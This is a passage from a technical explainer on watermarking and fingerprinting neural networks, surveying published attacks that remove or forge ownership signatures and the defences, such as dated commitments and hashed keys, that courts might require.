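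Designers usually test their schemes against pruning and fine-tuning, and the 2017 signature survived both. Fine-tuning does not depend on the secret key, so it has no particular tendency to erase the signature, and pruning would ruin the model before erasing it.

### Writing a second signature over the first

In overwriting, the thief embeds a new signature with a new key and hopes that the training will scramble the old one. Uchida and colleagues tried this in 2017 on layers of three sizes, writing a second 256-bit signature into a layer that already held one and then reading the original.

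| Averages in the marked layer | Original bits read wrongly |
|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% (79 of 256) |
| 1,152 | 8.6% (22 of 256) |
| 2,304 | 0.4% (1 of 256) |

The thief's training moves the averages far enough to satisfy the new key. Because the old key's numbers are random, this move changes each of the old sums by a random amount, and a longer move flips more of their signs. The move is shorter in a larger layer, which has more averages. Writing 256 bits into 2,304 averages takes a move less than half as long as writing them into 576.

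A verifier who tolerates 20% errors would reject the signature at the 30.9% error rate. But an unrelated model would get 79 or fewer of the 256 bits wrong only about once in two billion tries, so a verifier who had fixed a looser threshold in advance would still have strong evidence.

The thief also has to find the marked layer. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2019 attack by Wang and Kerschbaum that easily detected and overwrote the 2017 signature. Embedding the signature changes the statistical distribution of the layer's weights. An attacker can infer the length of the message from this change, which helps in writing a second message over it. Wang and Kerschbaum's own scheme, RIGA, trains the network to hide such traces.

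Yan and colleagues consider overwriting a signature impractical because the thief rarely knows the owner's scheme, although most schemes are public. They also note that overwriting usually fails against more advanced schemes. A bigger drawback for the thief is that overwriting may leave the owner's signature readable. If both signatures can be read, each side can show a match, and the outcome of the dispute depends on whose key is older.

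### Changing the weights but not the outputs

Most schemes read a signature's bits from fixed positions in the network, but the network's outputs don't depend on those positions. A thief can therefore rewrite the weights to make such a signature unreadable without changing the outputs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that receive the same input. The first multiplies it by 2 and the second by 4, and each outputs its result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies the first neuron's output by 3 and the second's by 1, and adds them. For an input of 1, the sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10.

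The owner has hidden one bit in the next layer's weights, 3 and 1, with the key (1, −2). The reading is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is positive, so the bit is 1. The table shows three rewrites a thief could make.

| Network | First layer | Next layer | Output for input 1 | Reading | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons swapped | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | −5 | 0 |
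| First neuron rescaled | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| First neuron split in two | 2, 2, 4 | 1.2, 1.8, 1 | 2.4 + 3.6 + 4 = 10 | −2.4 | 0 |

The outputs also agree for every other input. In the last row, the key has two numbers but the layer now has three weights, so the calculation can't run as the owner designed it. The reading of −2.4 comes from using only the first two weights.

Rescaling works for any positive factor, because multiplying a neuron's result by a positive number never changes whether it is above zero. A thief can combine all three rewrites and apply them to every layer without knowing which layer carries the signature. According to Yan and colleagues, adding neurons requires no training and takes little more than drawing random numbers and doing a few arithmetic operations.

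### Nine schemes against added neurons

Yan and colleagues call the extra neurons "dummy neurons" and make them in three ways. The simplest kind has all-zero incoming or outgoing weights, so it contributes nothing. The second kind comes in groups that share the same incoming weights and have outgoing weights that sum to zero, so their contributions cancel. The third is made by splitting an existing neuron, as in the table. The attack can then shuffle and rescale the neurons to hide the additions, and it can also enlarge the filters of convolutional layers.

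The researchers rebuilt nine published schemes using the original designers' settings. The protected networks included image classifiers, an image generator and a program that writes captions. The attack didn't change the networks' performance. For example, the network with the 2017 signature had 91.55% accuracy both before and after the attack.

For eight of the nine schemes, extraction stopped working because the marked layer no longer had the expected size. Yan and colleagues therefore had the verifier delete the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer fit. Even then, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons usually pushed the bit error rate past the limit for a match, which is between 34.5% and 46.3% depending on the scheme. The reported rates include 47.6% for DeepSigns and 57.6% for the greedy-residuals scheme, about what an unrelated network would give.

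Adding 1% dummy neurons made the QR code in a sparsity mask unreadable. Yan and colleagues still expect this scheme to hold up better than the others if the verifier handles the change in size properly. One reason may be that rescaling does not change a mask, because a nonzero weight multiplied by a positive number is still nonzero. However, their own simple repair left a large distortion in the code, so the advantage would depend on a better repair.

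Fingerprints that rely on a network's internals have the same weakness. DeepJudge, a tool for recognising copies, uses six measures, four of which compare the internal values of two networks. When Yan and colleagues added zero-weight or cancelling neurons, the copy fell outside the limits for a match on all four, even with the repair. After neuron splitting, the repaired copy stayed within all four limits, so the damage depends on the kind of addition.

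### Looking for the extra neurons

A verifier who suspects this attack can search for the added neurons. Standard tools for finding unusual neurons detected the zero-weight ones most easily and were less effective on split neurons, whose weights look like those of the original network.

Yan and colleagues also designed a search for dummy neurons that assumes the verifier knows exactly how the attack works. Neurons made as a group have proportional incoming weights, at least in the first layer where the thief added any. The verifier merges them, adds up their outgoing weights and moves on to the next layer. This removed every dummy neuron, but all nine schemes still failed verification because the thief had also rescaled the neurons, and the verifier can't recover the original scale from the merged network.

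A verifier with the owner's reference model could compare its weights with the stolen ones and work out the original order and scale. Yan and colleagues expect this to recover the signature with some extra computing.

### Splitting layers and padding filters

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) attacks the structure in another way. A thief can replace a marked layer with two layers that together compute what it did, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. In a convolutional layer, the thief can surround each filter with zeros and pad the input to match. Neither change affects the outputs.

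This basic version defeats what Pegoraro and colleagues call a passive verifier, who follows the owner's instructions for one layer and gives up if extraction fails. An expert in a trial would probably try harder, and could multiply the two new layers together to restore the marked layer, or remove a border of zeros, which is easy to see.

Pegoraro and colleagues therefore developed an advanced version of the attack for use against an active verifier, who inspects the whole model and tries to undo the changes. It merges the second of the two layers the attack adds into the layer that follows, and fills the borders of the filters with small random numbers. These changes affect the model's outputs, so this version isn't an equivalent rewrite. It lowered accuracy by at most 4%, and they report that detection fell to the level of random guessing.

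The advanced version limits the loss by changing only layers that appear to carry a signature. It treats a layer's weights as a signal and separates the slow variations from the fast ones, much as an audio program separates bass from treble. The resulting values fluctuated less in the marked convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 than in the unmarked ones. Like the 2019 attack, this method finds a signature from its statistical traces, without a key. The evidence comes from two small image classifiers, so it is unclear whether the difference would be as visible in a large model.

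### Undoing the rewrites

Jiang and colleagues observe that dummy neurons have to leave a pattern, because extra neurons keep the outputs the same only if they are inactive, cancel one another or duplicate an existing neuron. Their recovery program, CANON, looks for these relationships.

CANON runs a set of test inputs through the suspect network and records when each channel is active. It then checks whether channels with the same on-off pattern also have proportional values. If they do, it merges or deletes the redundant ones and adjusts every later layer that uses them. In the small example, both halves of the split neuron always compute twice the input, so CANON would merge them and add their outgoing weights, 1.2 + 1.8 = 3, which restores the original.

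The adjustment has to reach every later layer because a layer in a modern image network may feed several others, and some designs add the outputs of two branches together. Deleting a channel in one branch without changing the other would break the network.

Jiang and colleagues tested the nine schemes on four image architectures: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The simulated thief added at least 20% more channels to each layer in five ways, then reordered and rescaled channels. After recovery, every signature matched as well as it had before the attack, with no loss of accuracy. Recovery typically took about ten seconds, and CANON deleted nothing from unattacked networks. Most tests used small images of handwritten digits, though they repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100.

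This full recovery depends on a reference model, the owner's clean copy. The verifier pairs each recovered channel with its closest match in that copy, allowing for reordering and positive rescaling. Jiang and colleagues certify the recovered layer as equivalent to the original if every pair agrees, and every run in their tests passed this check.

The results are much worse without the reference model. In tests on the four architectures with 20% more channels, between 33% and 61% of the bits were correct for eight of the nine schemes, which is close to chance. Jiang and colleagues write that these scores are typically better than those of the attacked model, but for the eight schemes both sets of scores are around 50%.

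RIGA was the exception, with 90% to 99% of its bits correct. Its trained reader may have learned to tolerate changes in order, or it may return the owner's message even from networks that don't carry it. Testing the reader on unrelated networks would help show which explanation is right.

Jiang and colleagues also repeated the attacks on ResNet-18 without deliberate reordering and rescaling, and the results show where most of the difficulty comes from. The table gives the share of correct bits for the 2017 signature after CANON had run, but without a reference model.

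| Extra neurons added by the thief | With reordering and rescaling | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 57.8% | 100% |
| Groups that cancel out | 57.8% | 100% |
| Split neurons | 43.0% | 57.8% |
| Mixture of the three | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Mixture that varies between parts of the network | 48.4% | 100% |

Extra neurons can often be removed because they are redundant. Reordering neurons adds no redundancy, since a network with the weights 1 and 3 works as well as one with 3 and 1. Splitting a neuron can also change the order, even if nobody deliberately shuffles the neurons, because CANON has to choose where to put the merged neuron.

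An owner with a matching reference model hardly needs the signature to show copying. When thousands of weights agree after their order and scale are corrected, the match is stronger evidence than a 256-bit signature. The owner still has to prove that the reference model, like a key, is older than the dispute.

The tests cover only rewrites that keep the model's outputs the same. A thief who fine-tuned the model afterwards might make the duplicate neurons drift apart, so that they are harder to match. The tests also leave out DeepEclipse's split layers and padded filters, which a thief could use too.

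Another limit, more important for recent models, is that CANON doesn't carry changes of order or scale across attention or layer normalisation. Nearly all large language models combine attention with some form of normalisation, so the published method doesn't show whether a scrambled signature in such a model can be recovered. The attack may transfer to transformers more easily than the recovery method, because transformers allow the same reorderings and rescalings that Fernandez and colleagues used to embed their messages.

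### The same thief against a trigger set

An equivalent rewrite of the weights leaves a trigger set intact, because the network still gives the same answers, including the prearranged ones. A thief can remove the triggers only by changing the network's behaviour, which usually takes training and some data.

*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents Dehydra, an attack for a thief who has the weights and knows that they carry a mark, but not which kind. A network marked with a trigger set has memorised unusual inputs and their labels. The thief doesn't need to see these inputs, because Dehydra uses the network's internals to generate images that resemble what the network has memorised for each label. It then trains the network to stop linking those images with the labels.

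The generated images also resemble ordinary pictures, so unlearning all of them would harm the network's normal performance. Dehydra therefore tries to separate the useful images from the suspicious ones. It also checks whether every trigger has the same label. When they do, the network's outputs for that label tend to be less sensitive to small disturbances, so if one label stands out, the attack can concentrate on it.

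In the main tests, the thief had 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Dehydra counted as successful if the network kept at least 90% of its original accuracy and matched too few triggers to stand out from unmarked networks. It met both conditions for all ten schemes, while ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate did so for only two.

Removing the five schemes that use a single label for all triggers lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Removing the other five lowered it by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Removing the scheme of Adi and colleagues, which uses randomly labelled abstract pictures, caused the largest drop, from 93.9% to 86.0%, and even then its match rate ended only just below the limit.

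That scheme survived when the thief had worse data, 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100. The match rate stayed above the limit, although accuracy fell to 80.4%. A thief with no images could still remove the five single-label schemes, because Dehydra can train on images it generates.

| | Signature in the weights | Trigger set |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | equivalent rewrite | Dehydra |
| Data | none | 1,000 labelled images, or none for five schemes |
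| Training | none | ten passes through a small dataset |
| Accuracy lost | none | 0.7 to 7.9 points |
| Can the owner restore the mark? | yes, in the image networks tested, with a reference model | no, because the network has unlearned it |

A thief can therefore disable a signature more easily than an output watermark, but the owner may be able to recover the signature. If a model carries both, the thief has to run both attacks, because rewriting the weights leaves the triggers working, and the short training in Dehydra may leave a robust weight signature readable.

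### Guarantees within a distance

Tests against known attacks can't show that a mark will survive new ones. Bansal and colleagues instead prove that a trigger set will survive any change to the weights below a certain size. They measure size as the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one weight changes by 0.6 and another by 0.8, the distance is 1.

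The guarantee applies to a special check that needs access to the weights. The verifier makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy and measures the share of triggers each copy answers as arranged. The median of these shares is the network's score. During training, the owner adds similar noise so the triggers keep working when the weights change.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the largest distance the thief may move the weights. If the original network's results are sorted from lowest to highest, the guaranteed score is the value a fraction Φ(−ε/σ) of the way up the list, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

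With σ = 1 and ε = 1, for example, Φ(−1) is 15.9%. If the verifier tests 10,000 noisy copies of the original, the guaranteed score is about that of the 1,587th worst, with a small allowance for sampling error. This is because moving the weights by 1 shifts the noisy copies by one standard deviation, and the two sets overlap so much that the median score of the new copies can't fall below the 15.9th percentile of the old scores.

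The table shows the guaranteed scores when the triggers are ordinary pictures with text printed over them.

| Distance moved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| MNIST | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The protection lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but lowers accuracy further.

These distances are short compared with how far a thief's training moves the weights. One pass of fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved the CIFAR-10 network by 2.85, and a learning rate ten times higher moved it by about 20. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would leave the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 passes in most settings.

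The mark often survived changes well beyond those the guarantee covers. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the noisy check still found every trigger, although a direct check through queries found only 9% to 11% of them. After distillation with a penalty on large weights, the noisy check no longer detected the mark on any of the three datasets. The guarantee therefore sets a lower bound on survival under small changes but doesn't predict whether the mark will survive larger ones.

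Some changes to the weights can be much larger than a distance of 1.8 and do no harm, and equivalent rewrites are the clearest case. Bansal and colleagues argue that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be pointless, because the worst change of that size lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. However, that result applies only to the worst direction, so it doesn't rule out larger harmless changes in other directions.

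Swapping the two neurons in the earlier example changes four weights by 2 each. This moves the weights a distance of √16 = 4, beyond a certified distance of 1, but leaves every output the same. (The proof for marks on output biases also measures changes by distance and has a similar gap.) Splitting a neuron adds weights that the original network doesn't have, so the distance isn't defined.

Leaving the certified region doesn't mean that the mark is gone. Swapping neurons wouldn't affect the noisy check, because the verifier adds the same kind of noise to every weight regardless of order. Rescaling can affect it. If a thief divides the first neuron's incoming weight by 100, from 2 to 0.02, and multiplies its outgoing weight by 100, from 3 to 300, the neuron still contributes 6 to the output for an input of 1. But noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the incoming weight now changes that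 contribution by about 300 instead of about 3. The noisy copies would give nearly random answers, and the triggers would appear to have vanished.

An owner with a reference model could reverse the rescaling and bring the weights back within the certified distance. Without a reference model, the owner could still send the triggers to the unaltered network and get the arranged answers, but the guarantee doesn't cover that check.

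## Forged signatures and false claims of ownership

A thief who can't remove the owner's signature can still present a forged one and claim the model. A dishonest company can falsely accuse a rival of copying its model. Both rely on gaps in the argument that if someone's signature can be read from a model, the model is theirs. That argument depends on four premises.

| Premise | How it can be false |
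|---|---|
| The key gives the claimed message when applied to the suspect's weights. | The suspect hands over other weights, or the claimant chooses the layer or the error limit afterwards. |
| An unmarked model would almost never match this well, so somebody embedded the message. | The claimant made the key to fit the weights. |
| The claimant embedded it. | The claimant stole the key, or saw it in an earlier dispute. |
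| Whoever embedded the message made the model. | A thief added a signature to a stolen copy. |

An expert can settle the first premise by rerunning the extraction, and good security protects the key. The other two premises are harder to defend.

### Making a key that fits

In the 2017 method, reversing all the signs in a row of the key flips the bit read from that row, so a forger can correct any wrong bit without changing the model. For example, to read 1010 from the unmarked small layer in the earlier example, with averages w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1), the forger draws four random rows and reverses the signs in any row that gives the wrong bit.

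| Random row | Sum | Bit | Wanted | Row in the forged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1.1, −0.4, 0.3) | −0.08 | 0 | 1 | (−0.6, −1.1, 0.4, −0.3) |
| (−1.3, 0.2, 0.7, −0.5) | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| (0.9, −0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| (0.5, 0.4, 1.0, −1.4) | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | (−0.5, −0.4, −1.0, 1.4) |

An expert who applies the forged key reads the message 1010, although nobody embedded it. For a 256-bit message and 576 averages, the forger draws 147,456 random numbers and reverses the signs in about 128 rows, which takes a laptop less than a second. This method works for any message on any model whose averages aren't all zero.

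The forged key also looks as random as an honest one. Its numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, where 0.6 and −0.6 are equally likely, so a row with its signs reversed is as likely as the original. If the forger picks the message at random, forged keys follow the same distribution as honest ones.

Training pushes a genuine signature's sums well away from zero, while many of the forger's sums will be close to it. This could reveal the forgery, but the forger can remove this difference too. If the 576 averages are typically about 0.02 in size, shifting each number in a row by 0.17 in the right direction moves the sum by about 2. That shift is hard to notice in numbers with a standard deviation of 1.

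Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, used a slower method to forge a key. They kept the marked network's weights fixed and adjusted a 256-bit key until it produced the message they wanted, which took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the network's training time. All the bits matched, even after they fine-tuned the network for two other tasks. The sums computed with the forged key had a different distribution from those computed with the real key, but the verifier checks only their signs.

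They also forged a trigger set in about 100 seconds by adding faint noise to pictures until the network classified each one under a randomly chosen label. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, the network still gave the intended label for 27.8% of the forged triggers and 25.0% of the real ones.

Fan and colleagues prove that if a model's performance doesn't depend on the key or triggers a claimant presents, a forger can always search for a set that fits. The proof assumes claimants may choose their keys freely. A defender can therefore either make performance depend on the key or restrict the choice of key.

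### Passports

Fan and colleagues made the network's performance depend on a secret key, a set of numbers called the passport. The passport layer, added after a convolutional layer, multiplies each channel by a scale factor and adds a shift, both computed from the convolutional weights and the passport. The signs of the scale factors spell out the signature. With a forged passport, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

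The owner can distribute the passport with the model, but running the model then takes about 10% more computation, and every user has to keep the passport secure. Alternatively, the owner can train the network to work both with and without the passport, and present the passport only in a dispute.

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) realised that a forger needs only scale factors and shifts that work, not the owner's passport. They assigned new signs to a ResNet-18's scale factors and retrained the network on the full training set. Accuracy returned to nearly the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. The same network can therefore work with several different signatures.

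A real forger would have less data, and with little data the scale factors rarely change sign during training. Chen and colleagues made sign changes easier by passing the factors through a small extra network. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, they changed 80% of the signature bits on an AlexNet with five passport layers and recovered 88.20% accuracy, compared with 88.88% for the owner. On a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, the forger reached 92.11% and the owner 94.81%.

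The attack was less successful on a harder task with 256 categories, where accuracy fell from 55.43% to 47.85%. A judge could treat a loss that large as evidence of forgery.

Chen and colleagues then adapted the technique to write signatures of their choice into networks protected by the 2017 method, DeepSigns, and the greedy-residuals scheme. They could read back every new bit, and accuracy fell by at most 0.61 points. Because this attack changes the network, the forger would have to pass off an altered copy as the original.

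### Registering the key before a dispute

A forger needs a model's weights before fitting a key to them, so the judge can check whether the key existed before the suspect's model. To prove that it did, the owner computes a short code, called a commitment, from the model, key and message, and has a trusted party date it. The code reveals nothing useful about the key, and the owner can't later find a different key that produces it. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key and the judge recomputes the code.

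According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), dated commitments make this kind of forgery useless. The owner can register the model before releasing it, so the forger can't get an earlier date. The commitment should also fix the marked layer, the reading rule and the error limit, since a claimant who can vary these has more chances to find a match.

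Few owners could produce such evidence today. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *FIT-Print* that no trusted registry exists yet, and suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one. Without a commitment, an owner could lose a dispute to a thief who registers the stolen model first.

*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) would prevent owners from choosing their keys. A trusted authority would turn a string supplied by the owner into the key, or everyone would do so with the same public one-way function, which is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. The key is a set of changes to the weights, and the trigger set has no effect until the owner applies them.

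An issued key can't be tailored to stolen weights, but a thief could still fine-tune the stolen model to carry a mark under that key. Fu and Li call this free-riding. They designed the registration step to guard against it, although the step doesn't directly prevent it.

### Deriving the message from the key

Another way to restrict the claimant is to require the message to be a hash of the key. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of bits, and even the smallest change to the input changes about half of them. The sign-flip trick then fails because flipping the signs in a row of the key also changes the message the forger has to match.

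The forger can only try keys one at a time. For each key, the chance that all n bits read from the model match the hash is 2⁻ⁿ, the same as for a match by luck.

Fine-tuning and compression damage signatures, so the judge has to allow some errors, which makes forgery easier. With three bits there are eight possible strings, so a random string has a 1 in 8 chance of matching exactly. If the judge allows one wrong bit, three more strings pass and the chance rises to 4 in 8. The figures for 256 bits come from the formula for chance matches. The last column assumes that the forger can test a million keys a second.

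| Wrong bits allowed | Chance per key | Average time to forge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | out of reach |
| 30 (12%) | 2⁻¹²⁶ | out of reach |
| 51 (20%) | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1.4 billion years |
| 64 (25%) | 2⁻⁵² | 130 years |
| 80 (31%) | 2⁻³⁰ | 18 minutes |

With a thousand machines, the forger would need about seven weeks at a limit of 64 wrong bits. At a limit of 80, an unrelated model would match by chance only about once in a billion tries, which protects against accidental matches but not against a forger who can make a billion attempts. A dated commitment prevents this, because the forger can't test keys against a model that doesn't exist yet.

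### NeuralMark

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes NeuralMark, a scheme that uses a hash to defend against both forging and overwriting. The final version appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026.

The owner generates a random key table and hashes it, optionally together with a name, into a 256-bit message using SHAKE-256, a standard hash function. The message also determines which weights carry the signature. The owner repeats the message along a list of a layer's weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. Each further round applies the same filter to the remaining weights.

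In the example given by Yao and colleagues, the layer has 16 weights, the owner's message is 1010 and the thief's is 0110.

| | Owner's weights | Thief's weights | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 16 |
| After one round | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | 0 |

Each round keeps about half of the weights. Image networks use four rounds by default, so only about one in 16 of the owner's weights should also be among the thief's. A thief who writes a second signature therefore mostly changes weights that the owner's signature doesn't use.

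The owner then averages the remaining weights in groups (pooling) and multiplies the averages by the key to read the bits, as in the 2017 method. Pooling spreads each change over many weights. After fine-tuning at a high learning rate, 97% of the bits were correct with pooling and 82% without it.

Verification requires at least 88.28% of the bits to be correct and the message to equal the hash of the key. Yao and colleagues put the chance of a forged key reaching this threshold below 2⁻¹²⁸. The threshold is 226 of 256 bits, for which their formula gives about 2⁻¹²⁶, but the difference has no practical importance.

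NeuralMark was tested on 13 architectures: eight convolutional image networks, three image transformers and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. Every signature bit was readable in all of them. For most of the image networks, accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed by less than one percentage point, although WideResNet-50 lost 1.3 points. The image transformers are a weak test of modern models, because they reached only 39% to 56% accuracy even without a signature.

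The next table compares three schemes on ResNet-18, with forging results for CIFAR-10. In the overwriting test, the thief knew which layer was marked, trained a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, and embedded a new signature at 1,000 times the strength the owner used.

| Scheme | Forged bits that matched | Owner's bits still correct after overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 100% | 53.9% |
| Greedy residuals | 50.7% | 49.6% |
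| NeuralMark | 48.6% | 100% |

The forging test was much weaker for the last two schemes, because Yao and colleagues tried only ten random messages against each. NeuralMark's hash should make a cleverer search fail too. The greedy-residuals scheme has no secret key, so a forger could read the bits the model already gives and claim them as a message, which random guessing doesn't test.

Overwriting with a higher learning rate did more damage to both the signature and the network. At a rate of 0.01, the network lost about two points of accuracy and 92% of the owner's bits were still correct, which is enough to pass. At 0.1, the signature became unreadable, but accuracy also dropped sharply. In a test that moved a network from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, accuracy was 52%, compared with about 72% after gentler attacks.

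The thief's own signature was fully readable after overwriting, so the network carried both signatures. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can still win a dispute by showing a copy with only the owner's signature, since the thief has no copy with only the thief's. This works as long as the thief can't remove the owner's signature.

NeuralMark's filter selects weights by position, so swapping two neurons would move the owner's weights to other places in the list. The tests don't cover this. NeuralMark protects well against forging and overwriting, but probably not against the rewrites that defeat other weight signatures without changing what the network computes.

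### Accusing an innocent developer

Dated commitments stop a claimant from fitting a key or trigger set to an existing model, but a dishonest accuser can prepare one in advance that will fit models trained later. Liu and colleagues did this with adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give the wrong label. Many of these pictures also fool other networks trained for the same task, even ones with a different structure and different training data.

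The accuser trains a model and several helper models, creates pictures that fool all of them, and registers the pictures with their wrong labels as a trigger set. A rival later trains a model independently. When the judge tests the rival's model on these pictures, it gives most of the registered labels, and the accuser's commitment has the earlier date.

The usual calculation of the probability of a chance match doesn't apply, because the accuser picks labels that other models are likely to give instead of drawing them at random. The table shows results for the trigger scheme of Adi and colleagues, with 100 triggers. The ordinary limit is the average score of a set of unrelated models and known copies, and the strict limit is the lowest score among the copies.

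| Innocent model | Triggers matched | Ordinary limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten categories | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

Rekognition is Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, and Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture or training data. False claims passed the ordinary limit for all six schemes they tested and the strict limit for five. Creating the triggers took less than 20 minutes once the helper models were ready. Even a model with 75% accuracy was enough for the accuser to pass the ordinary limit against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.3% accuracy.

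Training a model to resist adversarial examples helps only partly. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the ordinary limit for the Adi scheme. It also lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and it takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues prefer a check by the judge, who could train several independent models and reject any trigger set that also identifies those models as stolen. An accuser with access to the judge's models could design triggers that don't identify them as stolen, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or make them expensive. The check also needs dated commitments. Without them, the accuser can design triggers that work only on the suspect's model, and the check would miss them.

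### Fingerprints with a registered target

Tests that look for existing traits are vulnerable too. Many compare two models' outputs on chosen pictures and treat similar outputs as evidence of copying. Shao and colleagues chose pictures so easy that any good model would classify them confidently and correctly, so unrelated models gave similar outputs. On one test with dog photographs, this reduced the distance between unrelated models' outputs from 0.131 to 0.093, which is less than the average of 0.108 for genuine copies.

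FIT-Print requires the owner to register a target in advance, such as a logo drawn as 256 black or white squares. In one version, each square's colour depends on whether the model gives very similar outputs for an ordinary picture and a slightly altered version of it. The owner adjusts the alterations until the squares show the logo, without changing the model.

The judge treats a suspect model as a copy if at most 80 of the 256 squares are wrong. FIT-Print recognised every copy, including fine-tuned, pruned and distilled ones, and gave no false alarms in 144 checks of unrelated models. Five earlier methods that need only outputs wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of unrelated models.

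The calculated false-alarm rate of one in a billion applies to random pictures, not to ones an accuser has designed. Shao and colleagues tested a dishonest accuser who tried to make the logo appear in unrelated models as well. The error rates barely changed, but the researchers say they can't prove that other attacks would fail. The margin is narrower when a service returns only its top answer. Unrelated models then got 37% to 40% of the squares wrong on average, not far above the limit of 31.6%.

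### Are weight signatures exposed in the same way?

Liu and colleagues left weight signatures out of their experiments because these signatures don't use a trigger set and the researchers consider them too easy to remove.

A signature with a truly random key isn't vulnerable to the same attack. Adversarial examples work because independent models learn similar behaviour from similar data. A random key fixed in advance extracts only random bits from a rival's model, however similar the two models' answers are.

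A signature in the weights protects against false claims only if its key is random. Some weights follow the same pattern in most models, such as the LayerNorm parameters in the Korean dispute, which are positive and roughly equal. A key row of all positive numbers would give a 1 for any such layer, and a row of all negative numbers would give a 0. An accuser who could choose the key could therefore register one that extracts the accuser's name from models that haven't been trained yet.

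Requiring the message to be the hash of the key closes this gap, because the accuser can no longer choose which bits the key should produce. Schemes that let the owner choose more than a random key, such as RIGA with its trained reader and DeepSigns with its secret pictures, need extra care.

### What a careful judge should require

The claimant should produce a commitment that a trusted party timestamped before the suspect could have obtained the claimant's model. If the suspect says its own model is independent work, the commitment should also predate that model. The key should come from a public procedure that the claimant can't influence, and the message should be a hash of the key.

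The judge should also run the key on unrelated models with the same architecture. If the key is random, 256 bits from each of 20 models should give about 2,560 matches out of 5,120, with a standard deviation of 36. A total of 2,800 would show that the key is biased towards models of this type. This check can't detect a key fitted only to the suspect's model, because that key would match about half the bits in other models, as a random key does, so that kind of forgery can be detected only from the date.

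The error limit should depend on how many attempts the claimant could have made. If the date is reliable, the claimant had only one attempt, so a match with as many as 80 of 256 bits wrong would still be strong evidence. If the date is doubtful, the judge should rely on the hash and accept no more than about 50 wrong bits.

If the model carries two valid signatures, the judge should compare the dates and ask each side for a copy without the other's signature. The suspect should also have a chance to show training records, as Upstage did. Such records aren't conclusive, however. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that faked proof of training for less than the cost of the training.

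A claimant without a dated commitment should get little credit for a matching signature, even if every bit agrees, because anyone with the weights could have made the key. That claimant would need other evidence, such as the close resemblance between the two models that helped Douyin win its case.
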